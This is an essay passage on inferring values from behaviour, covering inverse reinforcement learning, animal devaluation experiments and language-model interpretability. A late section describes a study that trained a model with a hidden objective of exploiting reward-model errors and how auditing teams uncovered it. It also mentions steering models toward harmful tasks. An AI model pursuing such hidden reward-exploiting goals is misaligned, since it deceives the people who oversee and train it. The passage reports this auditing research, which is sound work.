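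An observer can resolve other ambiguities by changing the environment. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square y is slightly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path. If the observer rearranges the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent now goes to y, then y must be worth something. The distances also give a minimum for y's worth. If each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by a fifth, stopping at y is better than continuing to x only if y is worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, as much as x.

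An experimenter who could build any environment would need few of them. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, which eliminates half the remaining candidates each time. It then uses gambles between the best and the worst to place each remaining state on a scale, just as a gamble between cake and nothing placed the cookie at 0.7. Each environment can test every state at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ states and a permitted error of $\epsilon$. For 100 states and an error of a thousandth, about 24 environments are enough.

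Real experimenters can't do this. Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got the value of some square wrong by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible worked better. But the method also assumes that the agent acts optimally in every maze. The students who chose one bet but set a higher price on the other show how poorly people meet that condition when gambles are involved.

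### Rewards that cancel out

Amin and Singh attach rewards only to states. If rewards can also depend on how the agent moves between states, a further ambiguity appears, which researchers call potential shaping. In the form that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives, it replaces a reward function $R_1$ with

$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

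where $s'$ is the next state, $\Phi$ gives each state any number one likes, and the discount $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

For example, suppose a reward a minute from now counts 90% as much as one now, and let $\Phi$ be 10 inside the café and 0 in the street. Shaping then adds 9 when the woman walks in, subtracts 1 for each minute she stays, and subtracts 10 when she leaves. If she stays forever, the later losses come to $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, which cancels the 9 she gained. If she leaves after a minute, she loses 10, which counts as 9 because it comes a minute later. The total is zero whatever she does, so shaping never gives her a reason to act differently.

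Yet the two reward functions describe different people. One woman is indifferent to being in the café apart from the cake, while the other loves arriving and is slightly bored from then on. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics, a result restated in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Watching her in other cafés therefore wouldn't show which reward function is hers.

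An observer could resolve the ambiguity by also watching the woman when she is more impatient. If a reward a minute away counted only half as much as an immediate one, the later losses would come to 1 instead of 9, and the woman who loves arriving would go in even if there were no cake. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that behaviour under two different discounts can resolve the ambiguity for agents that randomise their actions to some degree. For such agents, behaviour in sufficiently different environments can also resolve it when rewards depend on the state and action but not on the state that follows.

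Shaping is a bigger problem for the input definition than for prediction. An assistant that only has to choose the woman's route can use either reward function, but if values are inputs, at most one of them describes her values.

### An agent that makes random mistakes

Nobody takes the best action every time. The Boltzmann model allows for random mistakes, with fewer of them the larger $\beta$ is. When there are only two options, the probability of each depends on the gap between their values $V$:

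$$P(\text{cake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(\text{cake}) - V(\text{cookie}))}}$$

If the woman takes the cake 73% of the time, $\beta$ times the gap must be 1. She could have a $\beta$ of 1 and value cake 1 unit more than a cookie, or a $\beta$ of 0.5 and value it 2 units more. The observer can't distinguish a careful chooser with a mild liking from a careless one with a strong liking, however many of these choices the woman makes.

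Random mistakes still help the observer compare the strengths of the woman's preferences. If she were perfectly rational, she would take the cake every time, whether she liked it slightly or much better. If she instead takes the cake over fruit 88% of the time, then $\beta$ times the gap between cake and fruit is 2. That gap is therefore twice the gap between cake and a cookie, provided $\beta$ is the same in both choices. $\beta$ might differ, since she may pay more attention when there is fruit on the counter.

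The missing scale matters most when an assistant has to weigh one person's values against another's. Suppose two flatmates each choose the window seat 73% of the time, and only one of them can have it tonight. If one has a $\beta$ of 0.5 and the other a $\beta$ of 1, the first chooses less carefully but cares twice as much about the seat. An observer can't tell this from how often they choose it. To compare how much they care, the observer would have to assume that they are equally careful, or that their values are on the same scale.

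The Boltzmann model is also hard to refute. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the model can explain any policy that gives every action some chance, if each action's reward is set to the logarithm of its probability. For cake and cookie these rewards are −0.31 and −1.31, which differ by 1, as they should. They explain what the woman does without reference to the future, even if she orders cake only because it will please her aunt. So a perfect fit to her behaviour is no evidence that she chooses the way the model assumes.

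### Beliefs that do the work of values

So far the observer has known what the agent believes. In practice the observer has to infer beliefs as well, and a change in beliefs can offset a change in values. Take a woman who carries an umbrella. She may think that rain is likely, or she may think it unlikely and hate getting wet:

| | Chance of rain | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if it stays dry | Expected value |
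|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks rain is likely | 0.5 | +4 | −2 | 1 |
| Hates getting wet | 0.2 | +10 | −1.25 | 1 |

In both rows, rain contributes 2 to the expected value and dry weather contributes −1. This works for any chance of rain between 0 and 1, and for any number of actions. If $p(s)$ is the probability she gives to state $s$ and $u(a, s)$ is her payoff, an observer who attributes some other probability $p'(s)$ to her can always compensate by setting

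$$u'(a, s) = \frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}\,u(a, s)$$

so that every action keeps the same expected value. In the table, the payoffs in rain are 2.5 times as large in the second row, and those in the dry are 0.625 times as large.

An observer might try to find out an agent's beliefs by offering her bets. Suppose she is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of paying £10 whatever the weather. This implies that she thinks the chance of rain is 50% only if £10 is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. She would also be indifferent if she thought the chance of rain was 20% and £10 was worth four times as much to her in the rain, when she would need a taxi. If £10 in dry weather has a value of 1, the bet on rain is then worth $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$. The lottery ticket is worth half of $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.6$, which is also 0.8.

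Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage's theory derives a unique set of probabilities from a person's choices by assuming that a prize is worth the same to her in every state of the world. In 1983 the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed how to do without that assumption by also considering what she would choose if the states had particular hypothetical probabilities. Suppose the woman is told that the chance of rain is 15%. If carrying the umbrella is worth +4 in rain and −2 in dry weather, its expected value is −1.1, and she leaves it at home. If carrying it is worth +10 in rain and −1.25 in dry weather, its expected value is about +0.44, and she still takes it.

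This test replaces one assumption with another, because the observer must assume that she believes the forecast. If she keeps carrying her umbrella, she may hate getting wet or distrust forecasters. In everyday life, asking her would usually settle the matter, but the observer must then assume that she reports her beliefs accurately. The umbrella case is therefore a simple counterpart to Winsberg's claim that values and credences are entangled in scientific decisions.

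### When the assumed model is wrong

People's mistakes are often systematic. One example is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's appeal falls steeply over the first few moments of delay and more slowly after that. One simple version divides the reward's value by one plus the delay in minutes. Someone sets out for a salad that is five minutes away, and after three minutes she will pass a doughnut shop. She values the salad at 8 and a doughnut at 4. At her front door, the salad appeals to her more, because its discounted value is 8/6 = 1.33 and the doughnut's is 4/4 = 1. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the salad is still two minutes away and its discounted value is 8/3 = 2.67, while the doughnut is available immediately and keeps its full value of 4, so she buys the doughnut.

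Suppose a woman buys a doughnut every day although she values salad more. An observer who assumes that she chooses optimally will conclude that she values the doughnut more. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't correct this, because she makes the same choice every day. *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2016) therefore builds hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into the observer's model of the agent. An observer using such a model can infer that she prefers salad, but only if the model's designers have thought of the kind of mistake she makes.

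*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Skalse and Abate showing that an observer with the wrong model of behaviour almost always infers a wrong reward function. The Boltzmann model, for instance, leads to the right optimal policies in the long run only if the agent takes the best actions most often. It therefore works for agents with some strange patterns of error, but not for the doughnut buyer or a smoker who wants to quit but buys cigarettes most nights.

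Hong and colleagues proved in 2023 that where actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. As a simpler illustration, suppose a driver always wants to brake for pedestrians, but her foot slips once in a thousand times. The Boltzmann model is wrong only about those slips. Under this model, braking 99.9% of the time means that $\beta$ times the gap in reward between braking and not braking is 6.9. If she also takes cake over fruit 88% of the time, $\beta$ times the gap between cake and fruit is 2. With the same $\beta$ for both, the observer concludes that sparing a pedestrian matters to her about three and a half times as much as having cake instead of fruit.

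These results concern worst cases or exact recovery, so they don't show that every slightly wrong model is useless. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Evans and others found that people have little trouble inferring each other's mistakes and allowing for them. People can presumably do this because their assumptions about each other are roughly right and they know of many more kinds of mistake than any of these models include.

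### Learning from cases with known rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues propose that researchers stop writing models of behaviour by hand. They train a neural network to predict reward directly from behaviour, using examples in which the reward is already known. The network takes recordings of what an agent did and a description of a state, and predicts the reward that the agent's task gives for that state.

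Schwarzer and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one experiment, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal without touching the object. After training on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards, the network inferred rewards for new tasks. The researchers then trained the arm on those inferred rewards. It closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for arms trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress, because no demonstration showed the arm picking up the object.

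In another experiment the arm always reached for the wrong place, in the most extreme case for the mirror image of the goal. The network still inferred nearly optimal behaviour, because it had learned from the training examples that the goal was at the mirror image of the place the arm reached for. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no observer could learn this from the arm's behaviour alone, and here the known rewards supply the missing assumption.

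Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that with unlimited data the method's estimate approaches the average of the rewards still possible given the evidence, weighted by their probability. The policy that is best for this average also has the highest expected return. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, that the network can represent the right answer, and that training finds it. If the behaviour fits liking coffee and disliking it equally well, the right answer is an average of zero, so the method can't remove an ambiguity that the training examples share.

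It also needs a lot of data. When Schwarzer and colleagues cut the training set to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each, and used demonstrations in which the arm circled the wrong place, the arm closed only 2% of the distance in the picking task and 50% in the easier reaching task. In some cases the labelled states left out places the arm could get to, and the arm learned to exploit rewards that the network had wrongly predicted there.

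The harder problem with people is getting the labels. In a simulator, the researchers write the reward function. A psychologist can tell volunteers to fetch a red cup and record how they do it, but people may pursue assigned goals differently from their own. The accountant who believes in giving might give money away efficiently if an experimenter told her to. Labels based on what people say they value would mark her as someone who values giving but never gives, while labels based on what people spend would not. Whoever chooses the labels therefore decides what counts as a mistake, and the network learns to repeat that decision.

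### Acting when several rewards remain

An observer can also accept that more than one reward function fits the agent's behaviour. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed giving every reward function a starting probability and updating it as the agent acts. This is useful when behaviour favours some functions over others, but if two functions predict exactly the same behaviour, their relative probability never changes. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that the woman is twice as likely to be careful as careless. If both possibilities predict that she chooses cake 73% of the time, watching her do so leaves the ratio at two to one.

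Economists often resolve the remaining ambiguity with a normalisation, which is a rule that selects one reward function from those that fit. A common rule sets the reward for doing nothing to zero. John Rust used a zero of this kind in his well-known model of when to replace an engine. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the idea. For each state, the observer fixes the average reward of the actions:

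$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s, a) = g(s)$$

where $\mu$ gives each action a weight and $g(s)$ is the average that the observer has chosen. If the agent follows the Boltzmann model and the observer knows the environment and the discount, exactly one reward function satisfies this condition and fits the behaviour.

The result describes the agent's values only if the normalisation is true of her. In the café example, a rule that staying put is worth zero would imply that the woman is indifferent to being inside, even if she is actually bored there. No behaviour under the same discount would reveal the mistake. The mistake doesn't affect comparisons between two policies in the same environment, because every reward function that fits gives the same difference in value between them. It does matter for predicting what the agent would do in an environment that works differently, or if she became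 more or less patient, and for interpreting the reward function itself. In some cases separate evidence can supply $g$, as when a hospital has recorded how patients fared under standard care.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep all the reward functions that fit, and choose the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. In their example, a simulated person called Alice likes driving past some objects more than others. The observer wants to know how much better, by her lights, it is to keep steering right than to keep steering left. The true figure is 0.39, but the observer has only six pieces of evidence, consisting of demonstrations and comparisons. Among the reward functions that fit, the lowest figure $m$ is −0.62 and the highest $M$ is 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, and the largest possible error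 is half the range:

$$\frac{M + m}{2} = 0.20 \qquad\qquad \frac{M - m}{2} = 0.82$$

An observer who picked an arbitrary function that fits the evidence, as most methods do, could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The method also shows that the six pieces of evidence established little. The range includes negative numbers, so Alice might well prefer steering left. In such cases, Lazzati and Metelli suggest collecting more evidence or accepting a weaker guarantee.

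The safest answer can be one that the observer knows to be false. If the woman's liking for coffee is either 1 or −1, the safest answer is the midpoint, 0, which would mean that she is indifferent. The approach also protects the observer only if the true reward function is among those that fit. An observer who wrongly assumes that Alice is optimal may have excluded it, and the calculated worst case then puts no limit on the actual error.

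### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer who knows exactly what an agent is trying to achieve, and that the agent is good at achieving it, may still be unable to predict from its past behaviour what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) demonstrate this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent, an AI system, acts on an internal model of causes and effects, and that this model is correct about the results of the agent's decisions in its training environment. The observer also knows those results, but doesn't know the internal model.

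Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. In the training environment 40% of patients do well on A and 60% on B, so the AI gives them B. It then starts treating patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had naturally. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree about everything in the training environment but disagree about these new patients:

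| | Do well on A | Do well on B | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One causal model | 20% | 80% | B |
| The other causal model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can't rule out either treatment, because the AI might have learned either model. The numbers show why. The 40% who already had that blood pressure will respond as before. All of them do well on B and half of them do well on A, which puts B ahead by 20 percentage points of all patients. The other 60% had a different blood pressure, and nobody has seen how they respond when a drug changes it. The AI may believe that all of them would do well on B and none on A, or the reverse. In its view, the advantage $\Delta$ of B over A could therefore be anything in the range

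$$0.2 - 0.6 \;\leq\; \Delta \;\leq\; 0.2 + 0.6$$

or between −0.4 and 0.8.

Past behaviour narrows the range, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1, and would narrow it further if the new situation had been common in training. If 90% of the original patients had already had that blood pressure, with B ahead by the same 20 points, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A. The range can also be narrower if the observer has seen the AI trained in several environments or knows something about which causes affect which outcomes. But if the observer knows that the AI has learned of a change in patients' blood pressure, but not what kind of change, no past behaviour rules out any decision.

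Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that the observer knows what the AI wants. Suppose the AI aims at its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure shows a patient doing well. The range then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the official measure, the range widens to the full −1 to 1. An error in the AI's beliefs about its training environment also widens the range, to about −0.55 to 0.88 under one modest limit on the size of that error.

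The observer learns even less about whether the AI intends to be fair. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair to a patient if the AI believes it would have turned out equally well had she belonged to another group, such as another sex. The observer sees how patients of each sex fared, but not how the same patient would have fared as the other sex. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are perfectly fair, and also with it believing they are far from fair. To find out which it believes, the observer would have to look inside the AI for its causal model.

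## What looking inside the agent adds

The proof that behaviour can't determine a person's values applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Worley bet that someone who could also watch the decision process would need to assume less. He granted that recording neurons is still observing behaviour in a sense, only in far more detail. But someone at the café counter who sees the woman take the cake has to guess what happened between her seeing it and reaching for it. A correct model of her brain would fill in much of that, and Worley hoped that the remaining normative assumptions would be "smaller", though he didn't claim that they would disappear.

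### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah objected that humans are easier to model than evolution, which generated them. He asked whether Worley really thought he could predict people better by reasoning about evolution alone than by looking at people and knowing nothing about evolution. Worley replied that he didn't want to stop looking at people. He thought researchers rely too much on evidence that is easy to collect today, and that there is other relevant evidence in whatever produces the behaviour.

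This makes the bet more modest, because data about the process would add to behavioural data instead of replacing it. It also makes the comparison with evolution less damaging. Evolution is a remote cause of what someone orders in a café, and we can learn more from nearer causes. A mechanic who opens the bonnet usually learns more about why a car stalls than the passengers do, even though the engine is more complicated than the stalling.

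Shah also said that he judges his friends' values by much more than their behaviour, and would want to do the same for AI systems. He would want to know what a system's training rewards, and to ask it hypothetical questions early in training, while people can still understand it. He and Worley therefore agree that behaviour isn't enough, but disagree about whether the extra evidence has to include a theory of what values are. Worley defended his project as neglected and unlikely to take much away from other safety research, since it needs different skills. Shah answered that one could say the same of most research on AI risk, and that Worley still had to show his project was likely enough to help. Worley didn't really show this in the thread, beyond appealing to Goodhart effects.

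### How much error an optimiser can tolerate

Worley thought that even Shah's richer evidence would leave a gap between the measure and the target, and that a powerful enough optimiser would exploit it. He thought friends do little damage because they achieve little. To show what happens when people can carry out their plans, he listed three policies from rulers he thought meant well: Stalin's collectivisation of farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan and Hugo Chávez's nationalisations. Shah asked why nobody had undone the policies if they were so harmful. He also asked whether Worley would make his friends ten times less intelligent, since it would be shocking if people already had exactly the right amount. Worley replied that, apart from outside threats such as asteroids, humanity probably would be safer if people were dumber.

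The dictators are weak evidence because they had more power than other people but no more foresight, whereas a friend who became ten times more intelligent would gain some of both. Worley saw this difference, but he doubted that the extra foresight would keep up with the extra power.

He had a more general argument elsewhere, which starts from the optimiser's curse. Suppose an assistant compares $n$ plans that are all worth exactly 0 to the woman. Its estimate of each plan is 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chances, so the estimates are right on average. The assistant picks the plan with the highest estimate, and on average that estimate is

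$$1 - 2^{\,1-n}$$

The assistant expects 0.5 with two plans and 0.998 with ten, but it always gets 0. The gap between what it expects from its best option and what it gets grows as it searches more options.

However, the woman is no worse off than if the assistant had picked a plan at random. The optimiser's curse implies that an optimiser will get less than it expected, which need not mean that it does harm. Harm requires large errors in the plans that optimisation selects, a condition on the tail of the discrepancy that El-Mhamdi and Hoang made precise. Shah was therefore right that calling Goodhart effects robust doesn't settle how much error is too much.

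Better measurement helps in the example. If the assistant's estimates were off by 0.1 instead of 1, its disappointment would shrink to a tenth. Worley hoped that measuring the process would shrink the gap in this way, but he doubted that anyone could optimise the target itself, because we have only observations of it. His proposal also addresses only one source of error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that approximation, estimation and optimisation errors in training guarantee some deviation from an objective, however well people have specified it. On that argument, an assistant trained on an exact reading of the woman's values would still deviate from them.

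### Making the food aversive

Experimenters can sometimes tell whether a particular value is an input to a particular action without looking inside the agent. They change the value, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes. Psychologists call the standard version of this test outcome devaluation.

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet. One kind arrived when a rat pressed a lever, and the other arrived whatever the rat did. They then paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, until the rats refused that food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food. Rats that had come to refuse the food they used to earn pressed less than rats that had come to refuse the free food.

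Withholding the food matters because rats that still got pellets for pressing could have learned afresh that pressing now led to something nasty. A drop in pressing would then have shown only that they learn. The free food allowed both groups to be made ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference between them. The rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with how they now felt about the food. In the notation for the decision process, Adams and Dickinson changed $v$, and the decision changed with it.

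The answer can change with practice. In 1982 Adams trained some rats for 100 rewarded presses and others for 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second, which went on working for food that they wouldn't eat. On the input definition, the food's value was still an input to their eating but no longer to their pressing. So we can't ask simply whether an agent values something. We have to ask which of its decisions the value feeds into. (Long training doesn't always have this effect. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats with two levers, each of which earned a different food, remained sensitive to devaluation.)

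Habits are harder to produce in people, at least in a laboratory. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty trained volunteers to press buttons for snacks, then devalued one of the snacks by letting them eat it until they were tired of it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (Sanne de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to show that extra training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Two of these were independent attempts to reproduce the 2009 result.

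People may keep consulting their goals for longer than rats do, or such tasks may be insensitive to the amount of training, as de Wit and colleagues suggested. A few days of training is also very short compared with ten years of ordering cake. Either way, repetition alone doesn't show that the woman in the café has stopped responding to how much she likes cake.

The test also depends on assumptions about what the experimenter changed. A rat that has been ill may find the pellets disgusting, or it may believe that they are poisonous, which would be a change in $b$. The theorem about planners and rewards still applies, because this is a test of behaviour. The rat might now like the food and act against its own ends, and we can rule that out only by assuming something about the effect of illness.

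### Whether the agent would adapt

Devaluation changes how good an outcome is, but an experimenter can also change which actions lead to it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses both kinds of change to define agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if somebody widened the pipe, so it isn't trying to block it.

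Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

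and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, and gives the mouse time to learn this. Going right would now succeed only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. It would also switch if the ice became so slippery that it usually went the wrong way.

The mouse therefore adapts to both the ice and the cheese. A further experiment shows which of the two it cares about for its own sake. If the experimenter makes the cheese arrive regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, applying this kind of procedure to every variable in a system correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the ends those decisions serve.

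This helps somewhat with the two thermostats, one with a dial and one wired to 20 degrees. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, both thermostats will still switch it on when the room is cold. Neither adapts, so neither is an agent, whether or not its target is a separate input. But a designer who knew about the heater would have built either thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent. Likewise, they count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, which can no longer change. The values that explain such a policy's behavior may then lie in its training rather than in the system people use.

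The procedure can also expose an aim that the designers never intended. To stop recommendation systems from making people's opinions more extreme, some researchers proposed rewarding a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But if the designers fit that model to data on past users, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the predictions and so what the system learns to recommend. The system adapts to how people's opinions shift, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that it may influence those opinions in a goal-directed way.

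One of their assumptions is that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation. A rat that has been rewarded for 500 presses violates this assumption, and so do most people some of the time. Without it, the experiments would show that cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it.

### Seeing the mechanism without the labels

Perhaps an observer could settle the matter by reading the mouse's algorithm. In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes several kinds of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can run the agent in any situation and see what it does. With white-box access, the observer can also follow every step of its algorithm. With structured white-box access, the observer also knows which modules hold beliefs, which hold preferences, and which select actions.

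Worley's bet concerns white-box access, but Armstrong argues that this access doesn't include labels for which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. Suppose a diagram of an agent shows observations flowing into two modules, which both feed a third that chooses an action. We could label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", or the other way round, without changing the diagram's shape. We could also shrink both to modules that only pass information along, and count everything else as the action selector. This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than the sensible labelling because it has fewer boundaries to specify.

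Labeling a module "preferences" requires a good reason, and Armstrong says that finding one is the whole problem. His solution is to add what he calls structural assumptions, which are claims about what preferences are like, until only something that is clearly a preference can satisfy them all. For instance, preferences change more slowly than beliefs, sudden changes in them tend to accompany personal crises, and a red face and shouting are signs of anger.

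No single assumption of this sort is reliable. A rule based on the speed of change would label lasting general knowledge as a preference, just as the stability filter did. Armstrong needs many assumptions that correct each other, and he says people have to supply them, because observation can provide at most white-box knowledge.

In the comments, one reader asked what happens if none of the agent's parts corresponds to preferences. If its algorithm has parameters $a, b, c, \dots$, its preferences might be

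$$\text{preferences} = f(a, b, c, \dots)$$

where only the people looking at the agent ever compute $f$. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. That is close to the suspicion in *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* that a person may have no component that is "the values". Another reader was more hopeful. Hockey teams swap ends between periods, and describing a game is much easier if we separate what each team wants from how it plays, because then only the direction of the goal changes. If the separation makes prediction that much easier, an AI system might find it too, even if nobody supplied the labels. Armstrong answered that this may hold only for an observer who already has something like a human theory of other minds, and that researchers should investigate the question empirically.

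### Looking for an objective that somebody put there

Researchers can read and alter many AI systems part by part, which nobody can do with a human brain. A language model is a network of numerical weights. As it processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations, which anyone with the weights can record or change.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much such access helps. They first gave a model a secret objective, which was to exploit errors in reward models. These are programs, often used in training, that score answers as a human judge might. They trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors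 it had only read about, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective and not just a set of habits. In the terms of *Discovering Agents*, its behaviour depended on which answers it had learned would score highly.

Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed to find it.

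The successful teams had two advantages at once, so their result is weaker evidence for looking inside than it first appears. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of separate features that people can try to name, but they also searched the training data, which contained the invented documents. Nobody has a written record like that of how the woman in the café came to like cake. With only four teams, we also can't tell how much each kind of access contributed. And the teams' answers could be judged right or wrong only because Marks and colleagues had planted the objective themselves, which supplied the label that white-box access lacks.

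### A direction that predicts and changes choices

Other researchers have looked for preferences that nobody deliberately planted. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered two models pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and recorded which task each model chose to do. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task. They then looked for a weighted sum of a model's activations $x$ that would predict those utilities:

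$$\hat{\mu} = w^{\top}x + b$$

Gilg and colleagues call the list of weights $w$ the preference vector. On held-out tasks, the weighted sum correlated with utility at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When they added an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the scores for cheese-related tasks changed in line with the model's choices.

The vector could predict Gemma's choices without Gemma using it to choose. To test whether Gemma does use it, Gilg and colleagues added a multiple of $w$ to the model's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other while Gemma read the pair. Depending on the direction of the change, Gemma chose a given task about 1% or about 99% of the time, even though the text was the same. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

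The intervention changes one internal quantity and leaves the options and the text alone, which earlier sections could only imagine doing with people. The result is evidence that Gemma's choices, unlike the indifferent planner's, depend on some internal evaluation. But it doesn't show that $w$ and Gemma's values are the same thing. Gilg and colleagues found other vectors, at right angles to this one, that also track Gemma's choices. The vector that predicted Qwen's choices well did not steer them in the same way. In Gemma, steering and prediction worked best at different layers of the network.

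A vector that separates cases well can still steer a model's behavior poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions, such as requests for both plain text and a structured data format. The vector that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 when used for steering and produced refusals and repetition, whereas another scored 0.53. A rise in this score can also mislead, since more than 98% of the outputs in one setting that scored 0.276 were loops of repeated text.

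The label is also open to question. Gilg and colleagues trained their weighted sum only on choices between tasks, but it also gives higher scores to true statements than to false ones. They interpret this as a preference for truth. The weighted sum could instead measure something like approval, which covers both what a model accepts as true and what it treats as good. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, studied a single axis of this kind in another model and compared it with one axis for emotionally charged words and another for facts. According to Gilg and colleagues, steering along the single axis changed the model's answers to questions about value, sentiment and truth. If beliefs and preferences share a direction, Armstrong's worry about swapping their labels is a practical problem.

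It is also unclear whose preferences the vector represents. When instructed to play an evil character, Gemma favoured harmful tasks, and the same vector then scored them above harmless ones. A separate program that represents only a text's content still scored harmful tasks lower, so wording alone doesn't explain the change. The vector therefore seems to track what the current character favours. Steering along it made the evil character more evil but didn't have that effect on the ordinary assistant.

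Finally, Gilg and colleagues could call $w$ a preference vector only because they assumed that the model chooses what it prefers. If Gemma always chose the task it liked less, they would have found the same vector with the wrong sign. White-box access didn't remove this assumption, because they relied on the assumption to decide what to look for.

### Valence without any visible sign

One way around the problem is to get the label from something other than choices. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, took it from descriptions of feelings. They ran short passages through a model, some about states such as contentment and relief and others about states such as dread and frustration, and averaged the activations for each group. To get their valence vector, they took the difference between the two averages and removed directions that also vary in neutral text.

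Berg and Kaiser then told the model it was in one of two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", and asked it to describe its experience there. Over twelve turns, the model visited each zone six times. They added the valence vector during visits to only one zone. They then switched it off and asked the model which zone it would rather continue in. The design resembles outcome devaluation, since they attached good or bad valence to an option and then tested the choice with the valence absent.

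Positive steering made the model favour the zone, but it also made the model write more cheerful descriptions, which it could still read when it chose. To exclude this, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the descriptions without steering. They then steered it only while it reprocessed the text about one zone. A model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, in what engineers call a KV cache, so the steering left a trace there while every visible word stayed the same. If $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of choosing the steered and the unsteered zone, the effect of the hidden trace is

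$$\Delta m = m_{\text{steered cache}} - m_{\text{unsteered cache}}, \qquad m = \log\frac{p_S}{p_U}$$

For a model that was otherwise indifferent, a $\Delta m$ of 0.69 would mean choosing the steered zone twice as often as the other.

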